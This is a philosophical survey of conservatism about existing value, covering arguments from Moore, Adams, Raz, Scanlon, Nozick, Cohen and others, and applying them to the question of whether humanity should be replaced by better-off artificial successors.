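# Conservatism about existing value and the replacement of humanity by superior successors

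## The replacement problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

Conservatism about existing value is the view in moral philosophy that there is reason to preserve a valuable thing that already exists, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the view its best-known defence in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), using examples that include a fine statue and an Oxford college. Other philosophers have since asked whether it applies to humanity as a whole. If people could build artificial minds, and a future full of such minds would contain more total value than continued human life, would there be any reason to keep humanity?

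The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once people can design artificial creatures who have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, the "good and decent thing" is for humans to engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those creatures. This report calls such beings successors. It uses replacement to mean ending one valuable thing so that another can exist in its place.

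### The total view

The argument for replacement is simplest on the total view, which ranks as best the outcome with the greatest sum of value, whoever or whatever bears it. In the utilitarian version the value in question is welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, sets out the procedure. Give every individual in an outcome a number for lifetime welfare, then add up the numbers:

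V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

One outcome is at least as good as another exactly when its V is at least as large. V sums the value of the lives in an outcome, regardless of whose lives they are. Replacing a life worth 5 with a life worth 6 therefore raises V by 1, whether the new life belongs to a human or a machine.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares this conception of value with mass. If one 3-gram object replaces another, no mass is lost. If value works the same way, people are containers for it, and it would seem wrong to refuse to replace them with containers that hold more. Some utilitarians count beauty and friendship as goods alongside happiness. Nebel points out that they seem committed to destroying a beautiful painting, or ending a loving relationship, whenever a somewhat better one would take its place.

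Moral philosophers first encountered the problem when discussing animals. Peter Singer held that animals with no awareness of themselves are "replaceable", meaning that one may painlessly kill such an animal if one also brings into existence another whose life will contain at least as much good as the first would still have had. Singer wanted to exempt persons, but McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the exemption fails as long as the underlying theory requires people to maximise impersonal value, which is value that counts the same in whichever life it occurs. On such a theory, a person's wish to go on living is one more quantity in the sum, and the value of enough happy new lives can outweigh it.

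Utilitarians have a partial answer. In *Separate people have independent value*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes an agent who cares only about aggregate well-being. For that agent, choosing which of two equally worthy lives to save would matter no more than choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell finds this obscene, and proposes a utilitarian who has a separate desire for each person's well-being and so feels the loss of each person. This improves the utilitarian's psychology but doesn't change the verdict, which still favors the outcome with the larger total.

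The total view only ranks outcomes, though. It has implications for what people should do only if we add the premise that they ought to bring about the better outcome, or at least have reason to. A conservative may therefore accept the ranking and say that other reasons compete with the reason to bring about the better outcome. Mogensen also leaves open the possibility of a different ranking that gives weight to how long valuable things last.

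### A thing and its value

A banknote has instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to something else. Nebel imagines someone who picks up a $10 bill from the pavement just as a $10 bill flies out of their own pocket and reaches the stranger who dropped the first. Neither has anything to regret, because each cared about what ten dollars can buy, and each still has ten dollars.

Suppose we could score friendships, unrealistic as that is, and your friendship with an old friend scores 10. A stranger moves in next door, and you could have a friendship with them that scores 12, but only if you drop the old friend. Most people would refuse, and would think badly of anyone who accepted. The old friend is a bearer of value, meaning the thing that is valuable, and the score of 10 is the amount of value the friendship has. Someone who cares only about the amount has no reason to refuse the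 trade, but someone who cares about the friend does.

Friends and friendships also have final value, the value a thing has for its own sake and not as a means (also called noninstrumental value). *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) distinguishes final value from intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. People may value a thing for its own sake because of its history or its relations. A standard example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people may value for that connection even if an identical dress from the same workshop exists. The distinction matters for humanity because part of what people value in it may lie in its past, which no successor could duplicate by being cleverer or happier.

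A thing can have final value without being worth preserving against every substitute. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but Nebel observes that nobody has reason to keep one when a better one is available. So the conservative has to explain why only some things with final value should be preserved.

The last term needed is "pro tanto reason", which means a reason that counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed. Someone in a burning house has a reason to save a good painting, but a far stronger reason to save a child asleep upstairs. The reason to save the painting still exists when it is outweighed, so the rescuer can sensibly regret losing the painting without doubting the choice. Conservatives claim only a pro tanto reason to preserve existing value, and a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the bias towards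 existing value as "non-absolute". To show that replacing humanity would be wrong, a conservative must show both that this reason exists and that it is strong enough to outweigh the reasons for replacement.

### The standard case

A numerical example makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose continued human life is worth 100 units, counting everything of value from now on, and a future in which successors replace humanity is worth 120, after subtracting any losses the transition causes to people now alive. On the total view, replacement is better by 20 units. The successors' future could also be worth 200, 1,000 or a million units, and a reason against replacement that outweighs a gain of 20 may not outweigh a gain of 900.

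In this case, the successors are conscious and better off than humans. Without that stipulation, enough doubt about machine consciousness would justify keeping humanity without any appeal to conservatism. Suppose that the successors' future would be worth nothing if they weren't conscious, and that the chance of their being conscious is p. The expected value of replacement, its value weighted by that chance, is then 120 × p, which exceeds 100 only if p is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. Someone who accepts the total view but puts the chance at 70 per cent would therefore keep humanity, because the expected value of replacement would be only 84 units.

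Shiller makes the same assumption, that artificial minds could resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, and remarks that a sceptic who rejects it "leaves the moral question untouched". The successors in Shiller's argument fall in love, write novels and appreciate mathematics. They need not age, and they lack the cruelty and arbitrary prejudices that evolution left in human beings. If a good life needs some hardship, their designers could supply the right amount. The designers could also give them a wider variety of forms than human beings have, so their world need not be uniform. Objecting that the successors' world would be cold or dull therefore does not answer the standard case, because a cold or dull world would not be worth the 120 that the case assigns to it.

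### Three routes and coexistence

Humanity could give way to successors by killing, by childlessness or by gradual alteration, and the objections differ from one route to the next.

On the killing route, someone kills existing people to make room for successors. Hardly anyone defends this, and one can condemn it without being a conservative. McMahan gives two reasons. The first is that persons have a strong interest in continuing to live, because their futures hold a great deal of good and close psychological ties connect them to the selves who would enjoy it. Enough better-off newcomers might still outweigh that interest, so McMahan adds a second reason, a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. This constraint holds even when killing would produce more good, though perhaps not in the most extreme conditions. A reader who recoils from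 the killing route may be responding to the murders, and would recoil just as much if no successors followed.

Humanity could be replaced without murder if the last generation of humans had no children, lived out their lives, and left the planet to successors. Shiller proposes this, either as a single generational handover or as a gradual decline in which each generation is much smaller than the one before. The proposal excludes force and suicide, and the last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company.

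On the total view, it makes little difference whether replacing humanity involves anyone dying early. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Either act adds sixty years of good life, yet it is hard to believe that the reason to create is as strong as the reason to save. If it is weaker, then declining to create human children is much less serious than killing, and most of the case against replacement by killing does not apply to replacement by having no more human children.

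Some views reject impersonal value and count only effects on individuals who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Such a view undercuts the argument for creating successors, since never existing is not worse for them. It undercuts the argument for creating more humans in the same way, since the children the last generation never has are not there to be deprived. If the last generation is content to be the last, the end of humanity by the childless route is not regrettable on such a view, and on the total view it is a gain of 20 units. Anyone who still thinks there is a reason against it needs another basis for that reason, and conservatism offers one.

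The third route, gradual alteration, involves neither deaths nor childlessness. Humans change themselves and their descendants in modest, perhaps welcome steps, until their distant descendants have little in common with them. Whether this counts as replacement depends on what humanity is. Mogensen describes a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers. These minds were copied long ago from human brains and are still psychologically much like humans. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. Mogensen suggests that a conservative will naturally judge who belongs to humanity by their similarity in mind and body to the people who now exist, which would exclude radically alien descendants. Someone who cares mainly about which values govern the future will instead ask whether the descendants became alien for good reasons.

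The article *'Humanity'* adds that most people, when pressed, think of humanity more as a corporate entity, independent of its parts, and not simply as all living humans. Such an entity survives the death of every present member, as humanity has many times. Perhaps it could also end while its members' descendants flourished.

All of these cases can be compared with coexistence, in which humans and successors live side by side. Its value depends on how much they compete. With no competition, the total is 100 + 120 = 220, so keeping the humans is better even on the total view. Replacement becomes attractive only because resources are finite, a premise that Shiller's argument explicitly relies on. If humans keep a tenth of the resources and value is proportional to resources, the total is 10 + 108 = 118. Full replacement is still better on the total view, but by 2 units, compared with 20 if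 humans kept everything. A conservative reason far too weak to justify keeping the whole planet for humans could therefore be strong enough to justify keeping a tenth of it for them.

Shiller concedes something close to this, allowing that a token number of humans might live on in small communities for the sake of diversity. That would preserve the species but not most of the towns, languages and congregations that now exist. If those have value in their own right, coexistence on these terms saves rather little.

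### What conservatives claim

The conservative thesis is that there is reason to preserve an existing valuable thing even when something of equal or greater value could take its place. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) states the thesis for a more valuable substitute and qualifies it with "somewhat", which is sensible because the reason is pro tanto. The case of equal value is still useful because it isolates the disagreement with the total view. If humanity and its successors are both worth 100, the total view gives no reason to prefer either, but conservatism gives a reason to preserve humanity.

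The thesis applies to humanity only if humanity is itself a valuable thing of the right kind. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting the species to last. The first is that there should be as many happy lives as possible, and the second is that sustaining humanity is the fitting response to its final value. Only the second is a conservative reason. In the standard case, the first favours the successors, provided their larger total comes from more happy lives.

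The thesis has little to do with political conservatism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many writers treat political conservatism as scepticism about abstract reasoning in politics combined with an appeal to living tradition. A socialist can hold the thesis about paintings, friendships or the human species. The thesis also does not protect everything that exists. As Mogensen notes, Cohen refused to extend the conservative attitude to unjust social arrangements, even those with something valuable about them.

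People may also mean caution when they speak of being conservative about AI. A cautious person hesitates because the successors might be unconscious, miserable, or impossible to call back. These are good reasons in practice, but the standard case removes them by fixing the figures at 100 and 120. Once certain of those figures, a merely cautious person would no longer object, but a conservative still would.

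The conservative also does not claim that human beings are superior. The conservative accepts the figure of 120, which a believer in human superiority would dispute, and says there is still a reason to keep humanity. If the artificial beings were already here, with friendships and a history of their own, and someone proposed to replace them with a somewhat better human population, the same thesis would give a reason to leave them alone.

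## Love, irreplaceable things and a better species: arguments before Cohen, 1903 to 2001

It seems wrong to most people to drop an old friend because a neighbour offers a slightly better friendship. But G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, two British philosophers of the early twentieth century, held a theory that seems to require this, although both counted affection among the great goods of life.

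Rashdall named the theory ideal utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians hold that right acts produce the most pleasure. Ideal utilitarians also aim to produce the most good, but they recognise more kinds of good. Rashdall recognised four, which Skelton (2016), in *Rashdall, Hastings*, lists as virtue, intellectual activity, affection and pleasure. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore ranked personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty far above everything else, and held that every duty exists so that "as much of them as possible may at some time exist".

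### How promoting affection can require ending it

Moore's definition of duty obliges people to promote the goods on this list. *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, an earlier chapter of the same book, defines a person's duty as the action that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any alternative. An action is permissible if no alternative would cause more good.

Suppose again that the old friendship scores 10, the new one would score 12, and you can't have both. Switching would also cause your old friend grief and you guilt, which together take away 1. The total is then 11 if you switch and 10 if you stay, so switching is your duty. If the grief and guilt took away 2, the totals would be equal and you could do either. That the old friendship already exists and the new one doesn't makes no difference to either total. Moore accepted the same reasoning about killing. He held that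 to call "do no murder" a duty is to say that murder will never cause as much good as avoiding it.

Paintings are also replaceable on Moore's view. He thought that a beautiful object has very little value apart from anyone's awareness of it, so a painting matters almost entirely for the enjoyment it makes possible. If people would enjoy its replacement more, even after they had got over the loss, the exchange is an improvement.

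An ideal utilitarian might answer that dropping a friend is disloyal, and that disloyalty lowers the total. Rashdall argued similarly about equality. He denied that an equal distribution is good in itself but counted the will to distribute justly as a virtue, and so as a good. Skelton objects that if equal distributions have no worth, there is little reason to think the will to produce them has any. The same objection applies to loyalty, since if keeping the old friend matters only for the 10 units, it is hard to see why a determination to keep the friend should add further units. Nebel adds that, by this theory's standards, someone who destroys and replaces a beautiful object to increase the good in the world seems to have an excellent motive.

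The assumption that only outcomes count is a better target. Rashdall argued that nobody can judge an act without knowing its outcomes, and concluded that outcomes alone settle whether it is right. Skelton points out that this doesn't follow, because outcomes might always matter while something else, such as having made a promise, matters too. So there could be a reason to stay with the old friend besides the outcomes, though we would still need to say what it is.

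### Loving a person and loving qualities

Moore's account of affection makes the old friend easier to replace. He holds that affection consists largely in appreciating someone's admirable mental qualities and the way their looks, words and actions express those qualities. Other people may have the same qualities, and some will have more of them.

In his 1973 essay "The Individual as an Object of Love in Plato", the classicist and philosopher Gregory Vlastos complained that love as Plato describes it never reaches the whole person. In Plato's *Symposium*, the priestess Diotima describes an ascent, often called the ladder of love, that begins with attraction to one beautiful body. The lover comes to see that one person's beauty is the same as another's, and ends by loving Beauty itself. On Vlastos's reading, as Vasilakis summarises it in *A Neo-Platonic Dialogue on the Ethics of Love*, the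 beloved is then only a means to an end. Vlastos also pointed out that hardly anyone is a masterwork, so if we love people only for their virtue and beauty, our love leaves out their dull and ridiculous parts. *The Virtues of Platonic Love* calls a closely related difficulty the "Uniqueness Problem": the person we love seems to be more than another instance of a general property.

Scholars dispute whether Plato held the view, but the objection applies to anyone who does. Unselfishness alone doesn't answer it. Aristotle defined love as wishing someone good things for that person's sake and doing what one can to bring them about. *Gregory Vlastos 'The Individual as an Object of Love in Plato'*, a set of university notes, points out that one could meet this definition while wanting only some person to love, rather than a particular one. For example, someone who transferred the same selfless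 goodwill to a new person every year would meet it.

Moore had noticed part of the problem. He imagined someone who loves qualities exactly like, but not the same as, those that really exist, and judged this less satisfactory than a case in which "the very person loved" exists. But he attributed the difference to false belief, which lowers the value of the whole state. If you knowingly exchange one friend for another, you have no false belief about either, so Moore's point gives you no reason to keep the old friend.

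The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a more direct answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that love may begin with a person's characteristics but comes to attach to the person, and does not transfer to someone who scores higher on the same characteristics. It depends on what has actually happened between the two people. His essay "Love's Bond" (1989) offers an explanation. According to *The Metaphysics of Love* (Heaton and Roige Mas, 2014), the essay's central idea is that lovers join their well-being and decisions so closely that they form a new entity, a "we". Leaving a partner for someone with better qualities, or "trading up", would destroy the "we" with which the lover identifies, so someone who is ready to trade up has not fully formed one.

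This explains why comparing partners is reasonable before a relationship but out of place within it. Conservatives need a similar asymmetry between things that exist and things that might. But Nozick's version rests on the lover's own identity, so it gives outsiders no reason to want the couple to last. It also doesn't obviously extend to a statue, which forms no "we" with its admirers. People who identify with humanity might say something similar about the species, but people who don't would be free to trade it for a better one.

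Those who think love answers to reasons still have to explain what a lover should do when someone better appears. In *Possessing Love's Reasons*, Lau considers a "rationalist lover", who ought to love whomever she has most reason to love and who counts people's qualities among those reasons. She seems obliged to trade up. Lau replies that we often do possess most reason to love the partners we have. That may be enough for a normal romantic life, but it leaves open the cases in which the reasons favour someone else.

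In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), from which Nebel quotes, Nozick also asks us to treat everything "as having the profile of value it has". A thing's profile includes the kind of value it has as well as the amount. In responding to another person's value, Nozick wrote, we act "for his sake—not just the value's sake". Someone who regards a friend as 10 units of value may have the amount right and still respond in the wrong way. The proposal applies to paintings and species as much as to people, but it leaves open which kinds of value call for keeping the thing that has them.

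### Why a creator need not make the best

If someone is free to choose which beings will exist, is it a fault to choose any but the best? Leibniz thought that a perfectly good God had to create the best of all possible worlds. The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams argued in *Must God Create the Best?* (1972) that such a God could create a less excellent one. Adams saw two ways in which creating the less excellent world might be a fault: it might wrong somebody or treat them unkindly, or reveal a defect in the creator's character.

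Adams held that only actual beings have rights. The beings who would have lived in the best world therefore have no complaint, because they never exist, and we have no obligation to a merely possible being to bring it into existence. On his view, our duties to future generations are duties not to wrong them if they do exist.

Adams then turns to the creatures God does make. He describes a world that meets three conditions: none of its creatures would have existed in the best world, none is so miserable that it would have been better off never existing, and each is at least as happy as it could have been in any world containing it. None of them would have benefited if God had created a better world. Suppose that only the best world could meet the third condition, and a creature complains that God should have refused to make any world that failed it. Had God followed that rule, the creature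 would never have existed, so the rule could not have helped it.

Adams answers the charge of bad character with the Judeo-Christian virtue of grace, a disposition to love that doesn't depend on the merit of the one loved. A gracious person sees what is valuable in someone and doesn't worry about whether someone else has more of it. Plato, who did not recognise this virtue, thought that a creator would make less than the best only out of some defect such as envy. Grace doesn't favour lesser creatures, so a gracious God might still create the best ones, but not because they were the best.

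Adams spends the last part of the paper on an objection. A couple who want to raise a child with a severe intellectual disability take a drug that ensures they will conceive one. They care for the child devotedly, and the child is happy on the whole. Most people think the couple did something wrong. Adams agrees, but denies that they wronged the child, who would not otherwise have existed. The objector explains the wrong by the principle that no one may knowingly create a being less excellent than they could have created, which would also condemn God.

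Adams replies that the principle is too broad. We don't blame a man for breeding goldfish when he could have bred dogs. And if a drug could give parents a child with vastly superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness, Adams thinks they could decline it without doing wrong or showing any flaw of character. He thinks the disabled child's parents violated a narrower principle against deliberately having children who are notably deficient compared with normal human beings.

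The superhuman child is the paper's closest analogue to an AI successor. Adams's narrower principle forbids parents to have children who fall below the human norm, but doesn't require them to have children who exceed it. He explains the norm's importance by saying that God has purposes for human life that people should respect, so a secular reader would need another explanation. The paper sets utilitarianism aside without trying to refute it, and Adams says that an act-utilitarian would have to accept that God must create the best.

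Applied to replacement, the first argument removes one objection to keeping humanity, since people who decline to build successors do not wrong any successor. The second paper comes closer to giving a reason to prefer humanity.

### "A more excellent species"

Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, begins from the fact that people owe their existence to past evils. Without the First World War, Adams's parents would probably never have met. Large social decisions also affect who is born. An energy policy changes where people go and whom they marry, so after a few decades almost none of the babies born would have been born without it. If we burn all the coal and oil, the people of 2140 can't say that conservation would have been better for them, provided their lives are worth living. Adams still thinks we ought to conserve, chiefly because we should care about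 the kind of society our actions lead to.

Adams applies the point to a society that could let itself die out. Only a minority want to be parents, and they will have enough children to maintain the population only if everyone helps pay for them. A gradual decline over several generations would be better, on average, for the people already alive. Adams thinks such a society, or the whole human race, might well be justified in continuing anyway. Those who bear the cost can hardly call it unfair, since they exist only because earlier people bore similar costs.

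Adams denies that we are generally obliged to aim for the best possible society, whoever its members are, even if we may shape the future for reasons that go beyond anyone's benefit. He would "quite strongly prefer" the preservation of the human race to its "ultimate replacement by a more excellent species", and would "think none the worse" of himself for it. He says the same of someone who wants Chinese, Western or Welsh culture to continue, knowing that it takes up space and resources from which something more excellent could grow. Adams thinks a good person will make real sacrifices for things they love, even when those things are not the best available. Defenders of political liberty needn't show that free people are happier, or that liberty is objectively better than what a less free society could achieve, as long as the society they are striving for is good and worth loving.

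Adams argues that this love attaches to the particular content of our lives. His example is Helen Keller, whom a fever left blind and deaf at 19 months. Even if she would have had a happier life without the fever, Adams thinks the adult Keller had no reason to wish, for her own sake, for that other life, because it would have contained almost none of the projects, joys and struggles she cared about. He argues that our attachment gives us reason to be glad of our lives even if very different ones would have been better, just as we can be glad to exist although happier people might have existed in our place.

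Attachment of this kind grows with time. Ten years ago you may have had every reason to want the life you had planned, but you may now have reason to prefer the one you got because you love people you would never otherwise have met. Successors could rightly come to feel the same about a history that began with humanity's replacement. Their gladness wouldn't show that the decision to replace humanity was a good one. Adams holds that what is preferable before an action generally bears more on the moral quality of the agent than what is preferable afterward. He adds that gladness at existing should not erase sorrow for the losses that made one's existence possible.

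Together, the two papers make a fairly strong case that people may keep humanity. In the standard case, keeping humanity gives up 20 units of value, but if nobody ever builds the successors, no one exists who has lost that value. The argument is weaker once some successors exist and need the resources humans are using. The loss then falls on actual beings, and Adams allows people to impose losses on others for the sake of what they love only where they have a right to do so.

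Adams's position is also weaker than conservatism, because it only permits a preference. Adams argues that people who love humanity may prefer it to a more excellent species, which is a form of what later writers call partiality. Someone who did not love humanity and preferred the more excellent species would not be ignoring any reason that Adams identifies.

### Valuing as respecting and preserving

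Two later philosophers connected preservation to value itself. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), rejected the idea that a valuable thing is simply one we should promote. A person who betrays one friend to make several new ones does not show how much they value friendship. On his account, valuing something means seeing reasons for certain attitudes and actions towards it, and these differ from one thing to another. Valuing a historic building involves seeing reasons to protect it, while appreciating the value of human life involves seeing reasons not to destroy it and to want it to go well.

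Joseph Raz, in *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001), distinguished respecting what is valuable from engaging with it. Nobody can read every good novel or befriend every admirable person, so we may choose which valuable things to engage with, but respect is not optional in the same way. Someone who will never enjoy opera still has reason not to destroy what is good in it, and to help preserve it. Raz goes further than Adams, since this reason applies even to people who don't love the thing.

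Nebel cites both Scanlon and Raz in connection with a general conservatism about value. Scanlon's reasons, however, vary with the thing valued, and preserving is only one of the responses they support. Raz's reason to preserve is more general, but a utilitarian can also tell people to preserve valuable things, because destroying them usually lowers the total. The two positions differ only when someone offers a better substitute, and Raz's general reason does not by itself settle whether we should refuse it. Cohen later proposed the principle that was still missing, on which the reason to keep an existing valuable thing, whatever its kind, still holds when something better is offered.

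## Cohen's defence of existing value, 2004 to 2012

G. A. Cohen was an unlikely defender of any kind of conservatism. Michael Rosen, in *Jerry Cohen: An Appreciation*, recalls that Cohen arrived in Oxford in 1961 as a committed Marxist from a working-class Jewish family in Montreal, and he remained a socialist all his life. But McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism* (2019), quotes him admitting that for decades he had held "strongly small-c conservative" opinions on many matters other than justice.

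According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to the collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen wrote up his defence of existing value in response to a suggestion that All Souls, his Oxford college, accept outside funding. He wanted to explain why the college should stay as it was. Drafts circulated from 2004, and in November 2007 Harry Brighouse, in *The Truth in Conservatism*, recommended one to blog readers as a topic for Thanksgiving conversation. Cohen sent the finished paper to the editors of a volume honouring T. M. Scanlon in March 2009 and died later that year. The paper was published in that volume in 2011 and in Otsuka's collection in 2012.

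The two printed versions use different colleges as their example. Cohen replaced All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college because colleagues had feared that critics would mock the paper as special pleading by a member of an elite institution. Otsuka restored All Souls in the later version. The change matters to the argument because someone who loves his college has reasons to protect it that a stranger lacks. Nobody is attached to a fictional college, so if readers still think it worth keeping, attachment can't be the whole explanation.

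Cohen's conservatism also fits his socialism better than it may seem. Markets put an old building or way of life at risk whenever something more profitable could replace it. Cohen complained that Conservative politicians regularly sacrificed things they themselves cherished to protect big wealth.

### The argument in five steps

Cohen's opponent is anyone who thinks that valuable things matter only because of the value they bear. Chappell, in *The Question of Conservatism* (2008), set out the reasoning of one draft as a short list of premises. With a point from the published paper added as step 4, the argument runs as follows:

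1. A thing that has final value deserves to be cherished.
2. To cherish a thing is, in part, to have reason to regret its destruction as such. That means regretting that this thing is gone, whether or not there is now less value in the world.
3. Someone who cares only about the amount of value never has reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such.
4. Such a person would gladly swap the thing for something slightly better, and so treats it as a mere vessel of value.
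5. We are therefore right to favour keeping existing valuable things, even when something somewhat better could replace them.

Chappell called this the best objection to utilitarianism he had encountered, but doubted step 1. A utilitarian can say that a thing has final value if its existence makes the world better in itself, and that this implies nothing about whether we should cherish it. Perhaps only the things we love merit cherishing, and perhaps even love is a fortunate distortion of our preferences that no reason supports. Step 1 is more plausible if "deserves" means that cherishing is warranted but not required. Nobody could cherish every good painting, but we can recognise that each is worth cherishing, much as Raz thought we could respect good novels we will never read. Even so, the step is too broad, since a pleasant sensation has final value and nobody need cherish it.

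Cohen supports step 2 by looking at how we use the word "cherish". You can sensibly say that you will value a thing until something better comes along. If you say that you will cherish it until then, you may be predicting your behaviour correctly, but you aren't describing a decision to cherish it. For example, someone who happily replaces a Tintoretto with a slightly better Picasso never cherished the Tintoretto.

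A commenter on Chappell's later post *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008) objected that the argument depends entirely on the word "happily", since people do give up things they cherish for better ones, but reluctantly and with great regret. Chappell replied that reluctance alone doesn't capture the difference between giving up something you have and passing up something you could have had. You might choose a better-paid job over one that would bring you more friends, but be unwilling to give up a friend you already have for money. Similarly, a buyer who owns neither painting can choose the Picasso without regret.

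Step 3 is close to true by definition. When nothing replaces a loss, someone who cares only about the amount of value will regret the missing value. But few utilitarians need to be like that. Chappell proposed elsewhere a utilitarian who has a separate desire for each person's well-being. This utilitarian regrets every loss and still makes every exchange that raises the total. So someone can regret a thing's destruction as such and still think they ought to destroy it, even for a small gain.

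### From regret to a reason to preserve

The last step is the hardest to defend, but there is a natural case for it. If the destruction of a statue would be regrettable as such, then it is a drawback of the exchange, and a drawback is a reason against making the exchange. The reason may be small, but Cohen needs only a pro tanto reason.

Some losses are regrettable even though we have no reason to prevent them. Parents may regret the end of a child's infancy without having any reason to prolong it. Cohen made an exception for bonfires and shooting stars, because it is in their nature to end, and Nebel adds chalk drawings on pavements. Regret at losing something is therefore evidence of a reason to preserve it only if it is the kind of thing that ought to last, and Cohen needs a way to tell which things those are.

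Nebel also doubts that steps 1 to 4 rule out the exchange. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it in the course of acquiring another of her dresses that is just as valuable. Even if you cared about the first dress itself and never thought of it as a vessel of value, it isn't obvious that you have much to regret. Cohen has shown that one motive for swapping valuable things is bad, but people may have other motives for the same swap.

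Someone can also care about valuable things without favouring the ones that already exist. Quigley discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who wants to paint new pictures. She isn't trying to maximise beauty in the world, so she doesn't treat her pictures as vessels for it, but she has no special interest in preserving pictures either. Quigley adds that Jill might destroy one of her own works to make another that she knows will be worse. Cohen took seriously a similar example from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, and wrote that if he reworked the paper, he would relax its emphasis on things that now exist.

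That would be a large concession, because the emphasis on existing things separates his view from a general love of good things. Cohen relies on loyalty to fill the gap. In a passage that McPherson quotes, he writes that valuable things "command a certain loyalty". Loyalty does favour what exists, since nobody can be loyal to a statue that no one has made. If loyalty is the right response to valuable things, step 5 follows. But then loyalty is a premise, and the argument offers little reason to accept it to a reader who feels no loyalty. Cohen's argument works better as an account of what most people already believe than as a proof for those who don't. He seems to have thought that very many people already believe it, since he held that every sane person has the conservative disposition to some degree.

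### Particular value, personal value and the given

The five steps concern what this report calls particular value. Cohen describes valuing a thing "as the particular valuable thing that it is", which goes beyond valuing how much good it contains. The thing has to be good, but nobody needs to be attached to it. Personal value, by contrast, depends on a thing's special relation to the person who values it. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress. The dress may be ordinary, but a more beautiful one would be no substitute because she didn't marry in it.

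Cohen traces personal value to the attachments we form to particular things "because we need to belong to something". This ground doesn't rely on the five steps and is less controversial. Even a utilitarian can accept it. Chappell imagines a man named Bob who cherishes his Tintoretto. Utilitarians will advise against destroying the painting because Bob would be worse off. Cohen, unlike the utilitarians, would advise preserving it for its own sake, even if nobody were attached to it.

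Cohen's third idea is that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our own aims. He called the attitude of universal mastery "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane", and briefly applied the idea to altering human nature. He compared the idea to the scene in Gethsemane where Jesus asks God to spare him suffering and then accepts God's will. But he mostly set the idea aside as too deep for the paper.

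Other philosophers have tried to say what Cohen had in mind. Quigley takes the idea to mean that people who are always looking for improvements may live less happily than people who are content with what they have, even if most of the improvements succeed. McPherson thinks it is the basis of the other two grounds. He argues that if we accepted no limits on our wills, we would have nothing outside ourselves to appreciate, and so nothing worth choosing. Neither reading settles which given things we should accept and which we should change, so the third idea adds little to the case for keeping any particular thing. Diseases, for example, are given too, and McPherson agrees that we should correct evils where we can.

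### The statue and the college

Cohen imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a somewhat better one. The example is a good test of his view because statues have no interests or rights. In a more detailed version by Pugh and colleagues, Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique block of material, and could now destroy it and use the material to carve an *Eve* that everyone agrees would be even better. On Cohen's view, we should still keep *David*.

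In Pugh and colleagues' next version of the story, Michelangelo has enough material left over to carve *Eve* as well. Immediately afterwards he has an idea for a third statue, better than *Eve*, which he could make only by destroying *Eve*. The case for keeping *Eve* seems much weaker than the case for keeping *David*. Both statues exist and have final value, but *Eve* has no history of people admiring it. Pugh and colleagues conclude that we are reluctant to lose *David* mainly because of its personal value, which rests on a shared history, and that personal value is usually a stronger reason for keeping something than particular value.

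Someone who cares only about total value can explain the two cases without being a conservative. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that a thing's history may add to its final value, so *David* may be worth more than its replacement. Cohen thought All Souls could rightly refuse some changes that would bring it closer to a modern research university. But the college's old traditions may also have final value, and they may keep up morale among its members. Once we count all of that, the unchanged college might have more total value, and Cohen's example would not distinguish his view from his opponents'.

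To separate them, we have to count the history and the morale and then stipulate that the totals are equal. Sass does this with an old building that has historical significance and a new one that would make a better office. If the two are equally valuable overall, it still seems fitting to regret destroying the old one more than we would regret never building the new one. This suggests that the reason to preserve the old building is stronger than the reason to build the new one. If it is stronger by any definite margin, it will still be stronger when the new building is made very slightly better, and we ought to keep the old building even though it is less valuable.

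Sass also gives the consequentialist's reply that people who say they would keep the old building may be treating it as more valuable, despite what they agreed to stipulate. This is possible, because stipulated numbers are hard to keep in mind. But a consequentialist who gives this reply in every such case will never count anyone's judgment as evidence against consequentialism.

### The limits Cohen set

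Cohen wrote that conservatives refuse to replace valuable things "even (within limits) by something more valuable". He called conservatism an expensive taste because it gives up some value to keep things that have value. On his view, we should accept a replacement that is good enough. Pugh and colleagues add that, for Cohen, we should still lament what we have lost.

Ralf Bader's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews puts the limit as a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x has because it exists, then we should replace x only if

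y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose you own a painting worth 10, and the bias in favour of any existing painting is 3. You should refuse a painting worth 12, which is a gain of only 2, and accept one worth 14, which is a gain of 4. But if you mistakenly take the painting worth 12, the bias now favours that one, and exchanging it for the painting worth 14 would gain only 2. So you should keep it, even though you should have chosen the painting worth 14 at the start. Bader finds this strange. Cohen could perhaps accept it, since what people ought to do often depends on what they have already done.

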